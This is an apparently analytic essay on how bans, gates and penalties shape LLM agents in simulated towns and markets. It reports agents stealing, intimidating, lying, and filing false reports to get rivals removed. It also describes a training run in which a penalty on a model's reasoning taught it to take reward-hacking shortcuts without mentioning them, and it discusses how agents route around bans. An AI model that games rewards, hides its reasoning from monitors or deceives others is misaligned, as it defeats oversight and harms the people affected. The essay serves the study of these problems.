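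The argument about codes fits conspiracies better than lies, because conspirators both want the message to get through, while the victim of a false plea of poverty hasn't agreed to any code. Lies are hard to block because an agent can mislead without making a claim that a program can check. If an agent says it has no credits, a program can compare the claim with the ledger. But an agent with 15 credits could instead say that it doesn't know how it will get through the night, or ask for help without mentioning its credits. A gate would need to recognise every such hint, and it would sometimes block agents that really were in trouble.

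Designers can sometimes avoid the problem by restricting the form of a message. For instance, they could create a tool for requesting credits in which the program fills in the agent's true balance, so the agent could not lie about its balance in the request. However, agents could then no longer explain their situation or negotiate in the same message, and they could still lie in any other messages they were free to write.

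A simulation can also use a language model as the check, as Emergence World did for blog posts. The simulation enforces the model's rejections, since a rejected post stays unpublished whether or not its author agrees. But this guarantee covers only the posts that the model rejects, and the model can make mistakes or be persuaded. It might catch most false pleas, which would be useful, but designers could not promise that it would catch them all.

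### Why a town can have no crime and still die out

In Study 1, the gated town that collapsed had no crimes. Its agents ran out of energy. As in the original town, some agents in the study died while they still had credits, because they kept working and stopped recharging.

Refusing actions can't enforce every rule. Schneider shows that a monitor that only watches a program and stops forbidden steps can enforce only safety properties, which require that some bad thing never happens. *Runtime Enforcement With Partial Control* (2015) contrasts these with liveness properties, which require that some good thing does happen. "No agent steals" is a safety property, and "every agent that runs low on energy eventually recharges" is a liveness property. However long an agent has gone without recharging, it could still do so on its next turn, so the monitor can never establish that the agent has broken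 the rule.

Requiring an agent to recharge within ten hours, rather than just eventually, makes the rule a safety property, because an agent that hasn't recharged by then has definitely broken it. A gate still can't enforce the rule, since the agent dies from not making a call and the program has nothing to refuse.

A program that also acts for the agents can do more than one that only refuses their actions. Before Study 2, the researchers made the program recharge any agent that had credits but no energy, and added warnings when energy was low. None of the five gated towns in Study 2 collapsed. The gate was the same in both studies, so these changes probably caused most of the improvement, although the researchers also changed other parts of the economy.

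Hyland-Wood and colleagues report that in Study 2, only the gated towns were stable in every run. This is weaker evidence for the gate than it seems, because their definition of a stable town includes a limit on crime. A town without a gate could count as unstable because of crime alone, even if all its agents survived.

Study 4 also suggests that crime had little to do with survival. No agents died in the five towns where the dishonest operator let crimes through, while seven died in towns with no crime. The numbers are too small to suggest that crime helped anyone. A designer who wants to add a gate to prevent deaths should first find out why agents are dying.

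### Useful actions that a gate blocks

Schneider points out that a stricter rule also enforces any weaker one, but may block harmless actions. In the extreme case, a program that refuses every call would prevent all crime and make the simulation pointless. *Reasoning about Norms Revision* similarly argues that agents lose autonomy when violations become impossible.

Hyland-Wood and colleagues did not measure how much blocking actions hindered the agents. They blocked four of the 39 tools, all of them for crimes, so honest agents may have lost very little, though Anchor wasted many calls on attempts that could not succeed. They cite CaMeL, a defence that stops untrusted data from changing what an agent does. An agent completed 77% of the tasks in a standard test with CaMeL and 67% with a stricter version, compared with 84% without any defence. Those tasks have little in common with life in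 a simulated town, so the figures don't indicate how much a gate would hinder agents there.

The drawbacks of a gate depend heavily on which action it blocks. To stop agents from falsely claiming to be out of credits, a designer could disable the tool for giving credits to other agents. These lies would no longer bring in credits, but an agent that really had run out could no longer get help from its neighbours, and some agents might die.

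A gate added late can also make earlier harm permanent. On the first day of the Grok town, Flora stole Anchor's credits. If the designers had blocked the theft tool a minute later, Flora would have kept the credits, and Anchor would have lost the most direct way of getting them back. Even if the gate worked as intended, the designers would also have needed to return the credits to be fair to Anchor.

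## Why a ban on one act can move the harm to another

A gate on the theft tool would have stopped Flora from stealing Anchor's credits, but it would not have changed whatever led Flora to call the tool. Flora could still have threatened Anchor until Anchor paid, or lied to another neighbour to get a gift. Either would have been displacement, a shift from a forbidden act to another that serves the same aim.

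A simple model shows when displacement cancels much of a ban's benefit and when it leaves a town worse off than before. There is little evidence of displacement in simulated towns, although a training run at Google is a fairly clear case of something similar.

### An agent that always picks the best act

Let *A* be the set of acts open to an agent on its turn, and let *U* measure how well each act serves whatever the agent is pursuing. The agent picks the act in *A* with the highest *U*. The designers then ban a set of acts, *B*, and the ban works perfectly, as a correct gate would. From then on, the agent picks the act with the highest *U* in *A* that is not in *B*. Each act also does some harm to others, which doesn't affect the agent's choice.

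Suppose an agent is short of credits and has four ways to get more. The numbers are invented.

| Act | Value to the agent | Harm to others |
|---|---|---|
| Theft | 10 | 5 |
| Intimidation | 9 | 4 |
| False plea of poverty | 8 | 2 |
| Honest grant request | 6 | 0 |

With no bans, the agent steals. If the designers ban theft, it turns to intimidation, and the harm falls from 5 to 4. If they ban intimidation as well, it falsely pleads poverty, and the harm falls to 2. It makes an honest request only after a third ban, on false pleas.

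A designer who counted only thefts would overestimate the benefit of the first ban. Thefts drop to zero, and each prevented theft appears to save 5 units of harm, but the real saving is 1 unit.

Every ban helps in this example because the acts that are worth more to the agent also do more harm, but this need not always be true. If intimidation does 8 units of harm instead of 4, the ban on theft raises the harm from 5 to 8, and it stays there until the designers ban intimidation too. They could avoid this by adding both bans together, but designers tend to add late prohibitions one at a time.

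A ban on intimidation alone would achieve nothing in either version, since the agent was going to steal anyway. The ban would still appear to work, because the log would contain no intimidation afterwards, although it would have contained none before the ban either.

### When a list of bans is enough

Let *u*\* be the value of the agent's best harmless act, which is 6 in the example. The bans are enough if *B* contains every harmful act with

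*U* ≥ *u*\*

and leaves that best harmless act available. Any harmful act that remains is then worth less to the agent than the honest request, so the agent does something harmless. If *B* leaves out even one harmful act worth more than *u*\*, the agent does something harmful. If it leaves out one worth exactly *u*\*, the agent could go either way.

Designers therefore need to ban only the harmful acts that the agent ranks above an honest request. If arson were worth 3 to this agent, they could leave it legal however much damage a fire would do. The acts that do need banning are hard to identify by watching, because an agent of this kind takes only its top choice and so never intimidates anyone while theft is available.

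The other way to meet the condition is to raise *u*\*. If an honest request were worth 9.5 to the agent, a ban on theft alone would be enough, and if it were worth more than 10, no ban would be needed. In Emergence World, *u*\* was low because an agent that ran short between its occasional grants had to depend on gifts or crime.

A list of bans that used to be enough can stop being enough when a new tool is added. Suppose the designers have banned all three harmful acts in the table, and someone then adds a tool that lets an agent charge its neighbours for entering a building. If using this tool is worth 7 to the agent and does 3 units of harm, the agent switches to it, and the harm rises from 0 to 3 even though every ban still works. A harmful tool worth 5 would make no difference, and a harmless one worth 7 would make the town safer by raising *u*\*.

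The list can also stop being enough even if nobody adds anything. If the town runs short of grant money and the value of an honest request drops from 6 to 2, arson becomes the agent's best remaining act.

### The nearest unblocked strategy

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write at length about aligning advanced AI, named this problem the nearest unblocked strategy. The fullest account is *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an article on the reference website Arbital. Its main example is an imaginary AI whose goal is to make people happy. At first, the AI tells jokes and helps landladies take out the rubbish. As it becomes more capable, it works out that it could give people heroin. The programmers notice in time and add a penalty of 100 units for giving people heroin.

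The AI then plans to use cocaine, so the programmers penalise every drug on the official list of banned substances. It considers inventing a new drug, then building a separate machine to administer heroin, then paying humans to do it, then running an advertising campaign for heroin. Each time, the programmers widen the penalty. After the last patch, the AI goes back to taking out the rubbish, and the problem seems to be solved. It then becomes too capable for the programmers to edit, and notices that it could alter people's brains so that they produce their own opiates.

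In this story, the AI can think of more options while its world stays the same, which has the same effect in the model as adding new tools to *A*. A list of bans that is enough for one language model may therefore fail when the designers switch to a more capable one, even if the town and its tools remain the same.

The word "nearest" also implies that the next-best act will probably resemble the banned one. *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* gives part of the reason: the banned behaviour probably scored highly by the AI's own measure, so acts that share most of its features are likely to score highly too.

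Whether a similar act does similar harm depends on where the gain comes from. A thief in Emergence World gains exactly what the victim loses, so any other way of taking the same credits without consent causes the same loss. The AI Village agents that emailed strangers at Christmas were trying to accumulate acts of kindness. The annoyance was a side effect, and there were ways to reach that goal without bothering anyone. Displacement is probably a more serious worry in cases like theft.

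Arbital limits the argument to AIs that search for ways to achieve a goal in settings too complicated for designers to describe every alternative. In noughts and crosses, a ban on playing in the centre won't move the harm elsewhere, because a designer can check all the other squares. The argument also requires that the designers cannot define exactly what they want. A chess program doesn't need a long list of forbidden moves, because checkmate defines success precisely.

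Agents in CoordX World, a simulated town, had only 39 tools, but some of these tools let them send messages containing nearly anything. A short list of tools can therefore still allow a huge number of different acts.

In the comments on the Arbital article, a reader called Paul agrees with the basic reasoning but doubts it will matter much. He thinks nobody is likely to build a system to maximise something while ruling out bad solutions with ad hoc penalties, because that approach looks "totally doomed". The reply is that he and the replier may really disagree about whether advanced agents will maximise anything over a rich set of options.

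Both points apply to simulated towns. Designers add ad hoc rules to them, one after another. But agents that run on language models have no explicit score to maximise, and one such agent, Anchor, often repeated calls that could not succeed. A model that assumes the agent always finds the best available act may therefore exaggerate how much harm a ban displaces.

### An agent that chooses by fixed odds

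Language models choose their output partly at random. A simple agent that does the same might pick each act with a probability proportional to the act's fixed weight. Banning one act removes it and leaves the other weights unchanged, so the remaining acts all become more likely by the same factor.

Let *H* be the total weight of the harmful acts and *S* the total weight of the harmless ones. The share of turns on which the agent does something harmful is

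*H* / (*H* + *S*)

If the designers ban only harmful acts, *H* falls and *S* stays the same, so this share can't rise. The same is true of the agent that always picks the best act, because the ban never removes a harmless act that it would have chosen. In both models, then, such a ban cannot make harmful acts more frequent, so it can increase harm only by shifting the agent to more severe ones.

For example, suppose a mild harmful act has a weight of 0.5 and a severity of 1, a serious one has a weight of 0.1 and a severity of 10, and harmless acts have the remaining 0.4. The average harm per turn is

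0.5 × 1 + 0.1 × 10 = 1.5

If the designers ban the mild act, the probability of the serious one doubles, from 0.1 to 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. The share of harmful turns falls from 60% to 20%, but the average harm rises to 0.2 × 10 = 2. A designer who counted violations would report a large improvement even though the town had become more dangerous.

A short calculation shows when this happens. Let *m* be the average harm per turn before the ban, and suppose the banned act has probability *p* and severity *s*. The average afterwards is

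(*m* − *ps*) / (1 − *p*)

which is greater than *m* exactly when *s* < *m*. In other words, the ban backfires only if the banned act is milder than the agent's average turn, counting harmless turns as zero.

That condition is hard to meet when most turns are harmless. In the Gemini town, which had the most total violence of the five, violations made up 5.3% of all actions. For an agent with that record, a ban would backfire only if the average violation were about 19 times as severe as the banned one (1/0.053). The example above needed an agent that did harm on most of its turns. If every agent in a town had the Gemini town's violation rate, designers could usually ban one act at a time with little risk of making things worse.

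The model also assumes that an agent immediately does something else when a call is refused. If the refusal uses up the turn instead, no other act becomes more likely, and the ban removes all the harm of the banned act. But because its weights are fixed, the model leaves out an agent's attempts to get round a ban. An agent with a strong goal probably makes more of these attempts, which would put it closer to the first model.

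The two models behave similarly when an act's weight grows steeply with its value to the agent. The agent then nearly always picks the best available act, so a ban mostly moves the agent to the next best one.

### Bans as incomplete contracts

Economists and legal scholars have studied a similar problem in agreements between people. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares the rewards designers give an AI with an employee's contract. A complete contract would specify what the employee receives for every action in every situation. Such contracts are almost never possible, because the people drafting them cannot foresee everything, each extra clause takes effort to write, and a court may be unable to verify some kinds of conduct. Even a simple agreement to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for 200 dollars leaves out what should happen if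 a hurricane destroys the crop.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that gaps in an AI's rewards are "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable", not just the result of careless design. The same is true of gaps in a list of prohibitions. A designer who sees an agent steal and bans theft has filled one gap but learned little about the others.

One result from this literature is that rewarding the measurable part of a job can make people do the rest of it worse. If a school pays teachers according to test scores, they may spend more time preparing pupils for tests and less on creative problem-solving, which is harder to measure. If a garage pays mechanics for each completed repair, they may persuade customers to buy repairs they don't need. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest that a designer should sometimes reward the measurable part of a task less strongly, or not at all, to protect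 the parts that nobody can measure.

A ban can shift harm to acts that are harder to detect. Designers can most easily forbid what the log records, such as a call to the theft tool, so an agent with the same aim may turn to something the log doesn't identify, such as lying. Recorded harm would then fall by more than actual harm. Agents in Emergence World's Claude town did lie, but that alone isn't evidence of such a shift, because nothing indicates that they would have stolen if theft had been legal.

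The advice about weaker rewards has a parallel for bans. In the version of the example where intimidation does 8 units of harm, designers who could not prevent intimidation would do better to leave theft legal. Few designers would be comfortable with this, and they would need to be fairly sure what the agent would do if theft were banned. But it is sometimes the right decision, especially if the act they can see is mild.

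Another idea from economics is to sell the firm to the employee, who then keeps the profits and bears the losses from every decision, including those no contract mentions. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest an AI equivalent in which a system that tags photographs on a social network is rewarded for the success of the whole network, not only for its tags. In the model, this changes *U* instead of removing acts from *A*. Yaeger did much the same in PolyWorld when he made parents supply a newborn's energy.

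### Evidence from the towns and the Village

The most direct evidence from a simulated town comes from a single run of CoordX World, in which the gate allowed each type of crime up to 30 times the Australian rate. When the agents had used up their allowance of intimidation, they switched to punching. Hyland-Wood and colleagues describe intimidation as the mildest of the four crimes, so the later crimes were probably worse. They conclude that a gate has to cover every harmful action, not just the most common one.

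Almost all the crime in that study was intimidation, so punching was unusual, and displacement is a plausible explanation for it. But this was only one of the 12 runs in which the gate allowed some crime, and Hyland-Wood and colleagues don't estimate how many punches the same agents would have thrown with no limit on intimidation. The number of crimes varied so much between runs with identical rules that the punching could have had another cause.

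An agent that needed only influence could have substituted a hug, since the town's prompt listed hugging as another way to gain it. But most of the intimidation in the study came from Anchor, whose profile called for conflict, and a hug would not have created any. This fits a later study, in which crime fell in three pairs of runs and rose in the other three when the researchers switched off the effects of influence. A designer who worked out *U* from the rewards in the game would probably have predicted the wrong substitute.

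The runs in which the gate refused all four types of crime are less informative about displacement, because an agent that switched from intimidation to punching would only have added another refused attempt to the log. In one of these runs, the agents made 75 refused attempts in three game days, so refusals did not quickly lead them to try something else. Repeating a refused call does no direct harm, so this persistence is safer than displacement. No one measured whether agents turned to threats or lies in ordinary messages.

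The AI Village may be an example outside a simulation. When the agents switched from email to contributing to other people's software projects, they were still approaching strangers for the same goal, and only the second ban led them to work that bothered nobody. This closely resembles the worked example, in which an agent reaches a harmless act only after several bans. However, some projects might have welcomed the contributions, so the intermediate step may not have been harmful.

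### A penalty that hid the shortcuts

The best measurements come from training a single model, not from a simulated town. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to a model's written reasoning. A shortcut is a way to get a high score without doing the task as intended. Models often discuss shortcuts in their reasoning before taking them, which gives developers a chance to notice.

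Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run that did not contribute to any released model. During training, terms related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features of its solutions that tend to accompany shortcuts became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

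At the start, about 11 of every 100 shortcuts were silent, and the model mentioned the other 89. If the 26% rise means that there were 126 shortcuts at the end for every 100 at the start, about 46 of those were silent and 80 were mentioned. Silent shortcuts would then have roughly quadrupled, while mentioned ones fell by only about a tenth. This estimate is rough because suspicious features in a solution are not a count of shortcuts, but it suggests that the 61% fall was mostly a change in vocabulary. A developer who searched the reasoning for the usual words would have thought that the problem was disappearing.

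Google also had a comparable run in which the penalty no longer applied to the reasoning, and the model kept mentioning shortcuts at roughly the same rate throughout training. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the silence about shortcuts. It is weaker evidence that the penalty caused the rise in shortcuts, since a model may discover more of them as training continues, with or without a penalty.

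The penalty had the same flaw as Ofria's early tests on digital organisms, because it applied to a visible sign of the unwanted behaviour. The model could avoid it more easily by omitting a few words than by giving up a shortcut that earned reward. But training changes the model over many attempts, whereas a rule added to a running town usually leaves the model as it was. The result therefore shows that a penalty applied during training can cause displacement, but not how often an agent that merely reads a new rule will look for a way round it.

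### Agents that grasp the purpose of a rule

The main objection to both models is that they treat a ban as removing one option without changing how the agent regards the others. A person who hears that theft is forbidden will normally assume that threatening a neighbour for money is forbidden too. An agent that understood the purpose of a rule might make the same inference, and a single ban could then prevent a whole family of harmful acts.

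Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield compare a worker and a robot that each have to carry boxes across a room. Halfway through the job, a vase appears in the way. The robot's reward depends only on the boxes, so it knocks the vase over. The worker's contract doesn't mention vases either, but the worker walks around the vase. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield explain that human contracts contain implied terms, which people fill in by predicting what their community would punish or condemn. They expect that any robust solution to alignment will need AI systems that can do the same.

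In the model, such an agent would subtract *λ* times the harm of each act from *U*, where *λ* is the weight the agent gives to the purpose of the rule. With *λ* = 2 and the original numbers, theft is worth 10 − 2 × 5 = 0, intimidation 1, a false plea 4 and an honest request 6. The agent therefore makes the honest request, and the designers need no further bans.

The weight has to be large enough, however. With *λ* = 0.9, theft is worth 5.5, intimidation 5.4 and an honest request 6, but a false plea is worth 6.2, so the agent lies. In this example, the lie is the hardest of the three to prevent because it does little harm relative to the agent's gain. An agent that cares moderately about the purpose of a rule may therefore give up the worst acts but continue the milder ones.

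Language models are in a much better position than the robot with the boxes, because they learn from an enormous amount of writing about what people find acceptable. Arbital's article includes the argument that a few examples of bad behaviour are unlikely to teach an AI everything people object to. This now seems less worrying for everyday offences, because a current model can easily recognise that using threats to take credits is much like stealing them.

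The Village agents' behavior is some evidence for the optimistic view. After the second ban, they turned to the subject of consent instead of finding another way to contact strangers. The complaints may have helped, because the purpose of the ban was clearer from them than from the ban itself.

An agent may still give little weight to a harm it recognises, as the sabotage among Anthropic's agents showed. Agents can also misjudge a rule's purpose. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield point out that the right way to treat the vase depends on the circumstances. If the boxes contain medical equipment for trauma patients, nobody may care about a broken vase, unless the patients believe it is sacred. In a town, an agent might interpret a ban on theft as a ban on asking neighbours for credits, and so run out of energy.

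Designers can make a rule's purpose easier to grasp by stating it in the rule. "Do not take credits from others without their informed consent" covers theft, intimidation and false pleas, while "do not use the theft tool" covers only theft. A gate can't enforce the broader version, but the message an agent receives after a refused call could state the reason. Researchers could test whether this helps by running the same town and gate with and without the reason in the message, then counting the threats and lies that follow.

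## Penalties after the act, and why some agents ignore them

Unlike a gate, a penalty works only if someone notices, reports and proves the act, the program imposes the penalty, and the offender then changes course. Some cases drop out at each step. If neighbours notice 80% of thefts, report half of those and can prove half of what they report, only 20% of thefts lead to a penalty. The last step failed badly in CoordX World, the most direct test so far. The agent that committed most of the crimes typically offended again one game hour after a penalty, on its next turn. But that agent's profile included an instruction to seek conflict, so the result is weaker evidence against penalties in general than it first appears.

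### When a violation stops paying

The standard account of how large a penalty has to be comes from the economist Gary Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*. Suppose a violation brings a gain *G* and the penalty is a loss *F*. Neighbours report a share *r* of violations, and a report leads to a penalty with probability *q*. The violation stops paying when

*r* × *q* × *F* > *G*

Hyland-Wood and colleagues apply this to intimidation, which gained the offender 80 points of influence but lost it 210 if a report was proven. Agents reported about one crime in three. In the version of the town with a signed record, *q* was 1, so the expected loss was 0.33 × 210, or about 69 points. In the version that relied on witnesses and police clearance rates, *q* was 0.486 and the expected loss was about 34. Both losses are smaller than the 80-point gain, so offenders could still expect a net gain from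 intimidation.

The report rate at which it would have stopped paying is

*r* = *G* / (*q* × *F*)

which gives 80/210, or about 38%, with the signed record and 80/(0.486 × 210), or about 78%, with witnesses. The version with the record was therefore quite close, since about five more reports per hundred crimes would have been enough. The version with witnesses needed more than twice as many reports as it got.

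The designers could have raised the penalty instead. At the same report rate, it would have had to exceed about 242 with the record and 499 with witnesses. In Becker's formula, doubling the chance of a penalty has the same effect as doubling its size. Research on people suggests that the chance matters more, but nobody knows whether this holds for language models. A larger penalty also does more damage when it falls on an innocent agent.

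### Two studies of penalties in CoordX World

Study 2 included five runs of three game days with no penalties and five with each kind of proof. Agents could report a crime only at the police station. Study 3 kept the two kinds of proof, let agents report from anywhere, and ran for two game days. The figures are totals over five runs.

| Version | Crimes | Crimes by agents other than Anchor | Reports | Proven reports |
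|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 2, no penalties | 191 | 39 | 3 | 0 |
| Study 2, witnesses | 267 | 18 | 43 | 17 |
| Study 2, signed record | 260 | 9 | 11 | 11 |
| Study 3, witnesses | 154 | 28 | 50 | 21 |
| Study 3, signed record | 118 | 11 | 39 | 36 |

In Study 2, both versions with penalties had more crime than the version without. This doesn't show that penalties encouraged crime, because the number of crimes varied so much between runs with the same rules. Runs with the signed record had anywhere from 2 to 123 crimes. Few victims walked to the police station, and the program imposed only 28 penalties for 527 crimes. Hyland-Wood and colleagues accept that this barely tested deterrence, so they ran Study 3.

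Making crimes easier to report had the intended effect. Agents reported about a third of crimes in both versions, up from 16% with witnesses and 4% with the record. The record proved 92% of reports, compared with 42% for witnesses, and the three reports it did not prove matched no crime. In four of the five pairs of runs, agents committed fewer crimes with the record than with witnesses. If the kind of proof made no difference, a result at least this favourable to the record would occur about 19% of the time, so this is only weak evidence that making proof certain reduces crime.

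Study 3 had no runs without penalties, so the nearest comparison is the town without penalties in Study 2, which had about 12.7 crimes per game day. Study 3 had 15.4 per game day with witnesses and 11.8 with the record. Even with easy reporting and certain proof, there was about as much crime as in a town with no penalties.

In Study 3, the penalized agent committed another crime after 49 of the 57 penalties. Seven of the other eight penalties came in the last two hours of a run, when there was little time to reoffend. Anchor, which committed most of the crimes in both studies, received 54 of the 57 penalties.

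Agents that reported crimes also suffered further attacks. In Study 2, offenders committed 28 crimes against reporters with witnesses and 33 with the record, although 25 of those 33 came from a single run. The corresponding counts in Study 3 were 15 and 17. Hyland-Wood and colleagues plausibly call this retribution. But most of the crime came from one very active offender, Anchor, and many reporters were probably its victims already, so some of them would have been attacked again anyway. To tell whether reporting led to more attacks, the researchers would need to compare how often Anchor attacked the same agents before and after they reported it.

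### Did penalties fail, or did they only fail with Anchor?

Becker's condition assumes that the offender wants what the penalty takes away. Anagnou and Salge similarly argue that agents can maintain a norm through punishment only if they can affect something the offender has a stake in and the offender treats the loss as negative feedback, or at least acts as if it does.

Influence probably mattered little to Anchor, since crime did not clearly fall when the researchers switched off its effects. If conflict was worth 200 points to Anchor, for example, intimidation brought it 280, and a loss of 210 would not have deterred it even if every crime had been penalized. The penalty process may even have given Anchor some of the conflict it sought, since, according to Hyland-Wood and colleagues, it treated a report as more conflict in its reasoning.

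By contrast, the other nine agents committed 39 crimes in Study 2 with no penalties, 18 with witnesses and 9 with the record. The numbers are small, but they fall in the order that deterrence would predict. The penalties can't explain much of this, because there were so few of them and, at least in Study 3, nearly all went to Anchor. The prompt is a more likely explanation, because it described how enforcement worked. With witnesses, the agents read that a reported crime might be proven, and with the record, that it always would be. If the decrease is real, this description probably restrained these agents, in which case the penalty worked mainly as a text rule.

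By the calculation above, the expected gain from offending still exceeded the expected penalty in both versions of Study 3. An agent that calculated this correctly would have kept offending. Anchor did, though apparently for other reasons, and the other nine agents rarely offended. Becker's condition therefore does not seem to describe Anchor or the others well.

The studies show convincingly that these penalties did not restrain Anchor, an agent whose instructions rewarded conflict. They provide almost no evidence on whether an ordinary agent reforms after a penalty, because only three penalties in Study 3 went to other agents. Hyland-Wood and colleagues acknowledge that this was a hard and narrow test. They also cite *Law in Silico*, a simulation in which agents committed fewer crimes in single decisions when they perceived the punishment as more severe. A useful next experiment would be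 to remove the references to conflict from Anchor's profile and keep the penalties unchanged.

### Penalties that remove the offender

A penalty can also take away the offender's means to offend, which works whatever the offender wants. In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, Ye and Steinhardt (2026) studied the most drastic version, which permanently removes the penalised agent from the simulation.

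Agents competed in three settings, where they marketed products on social media, ran rival chatbots, or fished from a shared lake. Half of the agents in each setting were "bad". Some of these had received extra training on bad advice and insecure code unrelated to the simulations, and others had prompts telling them to win at all costs. Agents could report one another for breaking the rules.

At first, the program immediately removed any agent that was reported. The bad agents soon used this against their competitors. In the marketing and chatbot settings, agents with the extra training filed many false reports, and the program removed good agents nearly as fast as bad ones. At the lake, the same kind of agents reported mostly real violations, probably because overfishing by others reduced their own catch. When the lake agents had the aggressive prompt instead, false reports removed most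 of the population within three rounds.

Ye and Steinhardt then tried four ways of handling reports more carefully. They scored each method on how well it removed rule-breakers while sparing agents that followed the rules. A score of 1 means the method did no better than removing agents at random. The table gives the range of scores across twelve combinations of setting and bad agent.

| What the program does with a report | Lowest score | Highest score |
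|---|---|---|
| Removes the target at once | 0.74 | 3.14 |
| Has a small language model check it first | 0.92 | 5.07 |
| Checks it, and removes the reporter if it seems false | 0.72 | 6.83 |
| Gives it weight according to the reporter's record | 1.25 | 7.65 |
| Does the same, with growing penalties for false reports | 1.77 | 4.47 |

In the last method, a reporter's reputation is

(2 + *v*) / (3 + *v* + *k*(1 + 2 + … + *f*))

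where *v* is the number of its reports that the checker accepted, *f* is the number it rejected, and *k* sets how heavily a rejection counts. Every agent starts at 2/3. Take an agent with ten accepted reports and ten rejected ones. If every rejection counted the same as an acceptance, its reputation would be 12/23, or about 0.52, so it could keep mixing true and false reports without much loss. With *k* = 3 and growing penalties it is 12/178, or about 0.07. The program checks a target only when the reputations behind the reports against it add up to 2/3, so it would take ten reports from this agent to trigger one check.

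The growing penalties came first or second in eleven of the twelve combinations. Removing false reporters scored higher against agents explicitly told to abuse the reporting system, but it also removed good agents that had made an honest mistake. The growing penalties are probably the better choice for a designer who doesn't know what kind of agents to expect.

These scores measure who gets removed, not whether a milder penalty would have changed anyone's behaviour. Removal would presumably have stopped Anchor after its first proven crime. But removal also makes a mistaken report more harmful and gives agents more reason to make false ones. In CoordX World, where a penalty did not eliminate a competitor, only three of the 39 reports to the signed record in Study 3 failed to match a crime.

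Agents that have the power to remove others might not use it. When the dishonest operator in Study 4 allowed Anchor's crimes and rejected all 42 complaints, no agent proposed removing Anchor or any other member of that organisation.

### Fines, a court and a mediator in one market

In *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies*, Ng and Shen (2026) compared several kinds of enforcement in the same world. Eighteen agents running DeepSeek-V3 each made one of three goods and needed the other two. An agent lost 1 point for each unit it made and gained 3 for each unit it consumed of a good it needed, so an agent that made two units and traded them fairly ended the round 4 points ahead. An agent could also cheat by taking its partner's goods and sending nothing back.

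The market ran for 200 rounds. The researchers added programs that always cheated, four after round 50, four after round 100 and eight after round 150. The table shows how many points the average honest agent earned under five of the eight arrangements they tested.

| Arrangement | Rounds 1–50, no added cheats | Rounds 151–200, 16 cheats | All 200 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mediator | 359 | 407 | 1,556 |
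| Automatic regulator | 318 | 319 | 1,288 |
| Communication only | 318 | 283 | 1,209 |
| Complaints court | 206 | 189 | 852 |
| Punishment by other agents | 189 | 160 | 685 |

The regulator was a program that monitored every agent's trades. It responded to repeated cheating with a warning, then fines of 2, 4 and 6 points, and finally a three-round ban on producing and trading. The regulator made no difference in the first 50 rounds but helped once the researchers added agents programmed to cheat every time. Fines could not have changed how those agents behaved, so any benefit against them must have come from the bans, which worked for the same reason that removal would have worked on Anchor.

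The other two kinds of penalty did worse than no enforcement. In one, an agent could give up 1 point to take 3 from another. Ng and Shen say this did poorly because agents left the punishing to others, but that can't fully explain the result. If nobody had punished anyone, honest agents should have earned about as much as they did in the market with communication only, but they earned 40% less even before the added cheats arrived. Perhaps some agents did punish and harmed useful trading partners, or perhaps the threat made agents reluctant to trade. Ng and Shen ran each arrangement only once, so the result may also be partly due to chance.

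The court charged 1 point to file a complaint. A guilty agent paid 5 points and the victim received 3, while an invalid complaint lost the filer another 2. Ng and Shen think the fee and the risk of a fine discouraged complaints. But if *c* is the chance of winning, filing pays when

3*c* − 2(1 − *c*) − 1 > 0

which is any chance above 60%. The court checked complaints against a public ledger of trades, so a genuine victim should have had a much better chance than that. If victims did stay silent, they misjudged their own interests, and a lower fee might not have helped much.

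The mediator prevented cheating instead of punishing it. If both sides of a trade chose to hand it over to the mediator, the program carried out the exchange and neither could cheat. Ng and Shen conclude that prevention works better than punishment. Their results fit this, but a single run with one model is weak evidence for a general rule.

The regulator had an advantage over the court because it didn't need anyone to report violations. The enforced rule in the simulated market that Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues studied didn't need reports either. Fines on profits in that market greatly reduced collusion among firms whose only goal was profit. Both penalties took away something the agents were pursuing, and both relied on figures the program could measure.

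Lies are much harder to penalise this way, because someone still has to judge whether a message was deceptive. Penalties are therefore least reliable for many of the acts that a gate also can't block.

### Who is willing to punish

When agents have to punish cheats themselves, each benefits from the punishment but would rather another agent bore the burden of it. Economists call this the second-order free-rider problem.

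In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested agents in a public goods game. Seven agents each receive 20 tokens a round and decide how many to put into a common pool. The program multiplies the pool by 1.6 and divides it equally. If all seven share one pool, an agent that keeps its 20 tokens reduces its share of the pool by about 4.6 tokens (20 × 1.6/7), so it ends the round about 15.4 tokens better off than if it had contributed them.

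Before contributing, agents choose between two groups, each with its own pool. In one group, members can reward or punish each other, and a member that spends 1 token on punishment takes 3 from its target. If six members each spent 1 token to punish an agent that contributed nothing, that agent would lose 18 tokens, more than it gained. Punishment therefore costs the group little, provided enough members take part.

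The models differed widely in how often they joined the group with penalties. Among the reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, o1-mini joined 28% of the time and o1-preview 48%. The rate for o3-mini was 43% at low reasoning effort, 100% at medium and 70% at high, so not all reasoning models avoided the group. Three of the four other models joined at least 97% of the time, and GPT-4o-mini joined 59% of the time. Joining did not always lead to high contributions. At medium effort, o3-mini always joined but gave only 11 of its 20 tokens on average.

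The models that cooperated well hardly punished anyone. This experiment copied an earlier one with people, who punished more often than they rewarded, by a ratio of 1.66 to 1. Every model preferred rewards, and GPT-4o used almost no punishment. GPT-4o's groups may have cooperated because punishment was possible, or because the model tends to cooperate anyway, so their high contributions are not good evidence that penalties work.

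One of o1-mini's explanations was that contributing nothing in a group without penalties would maximise its own payoff. An agent that reasons like this ignores a norm for almost the opposite reason to Anchor, and it should respond to a penalty that satisfies Becker's condition. However, it can avoid the penalty by choosing the group that has none. A designer could remove that choice, but someone in the group would still have to pay to punish.

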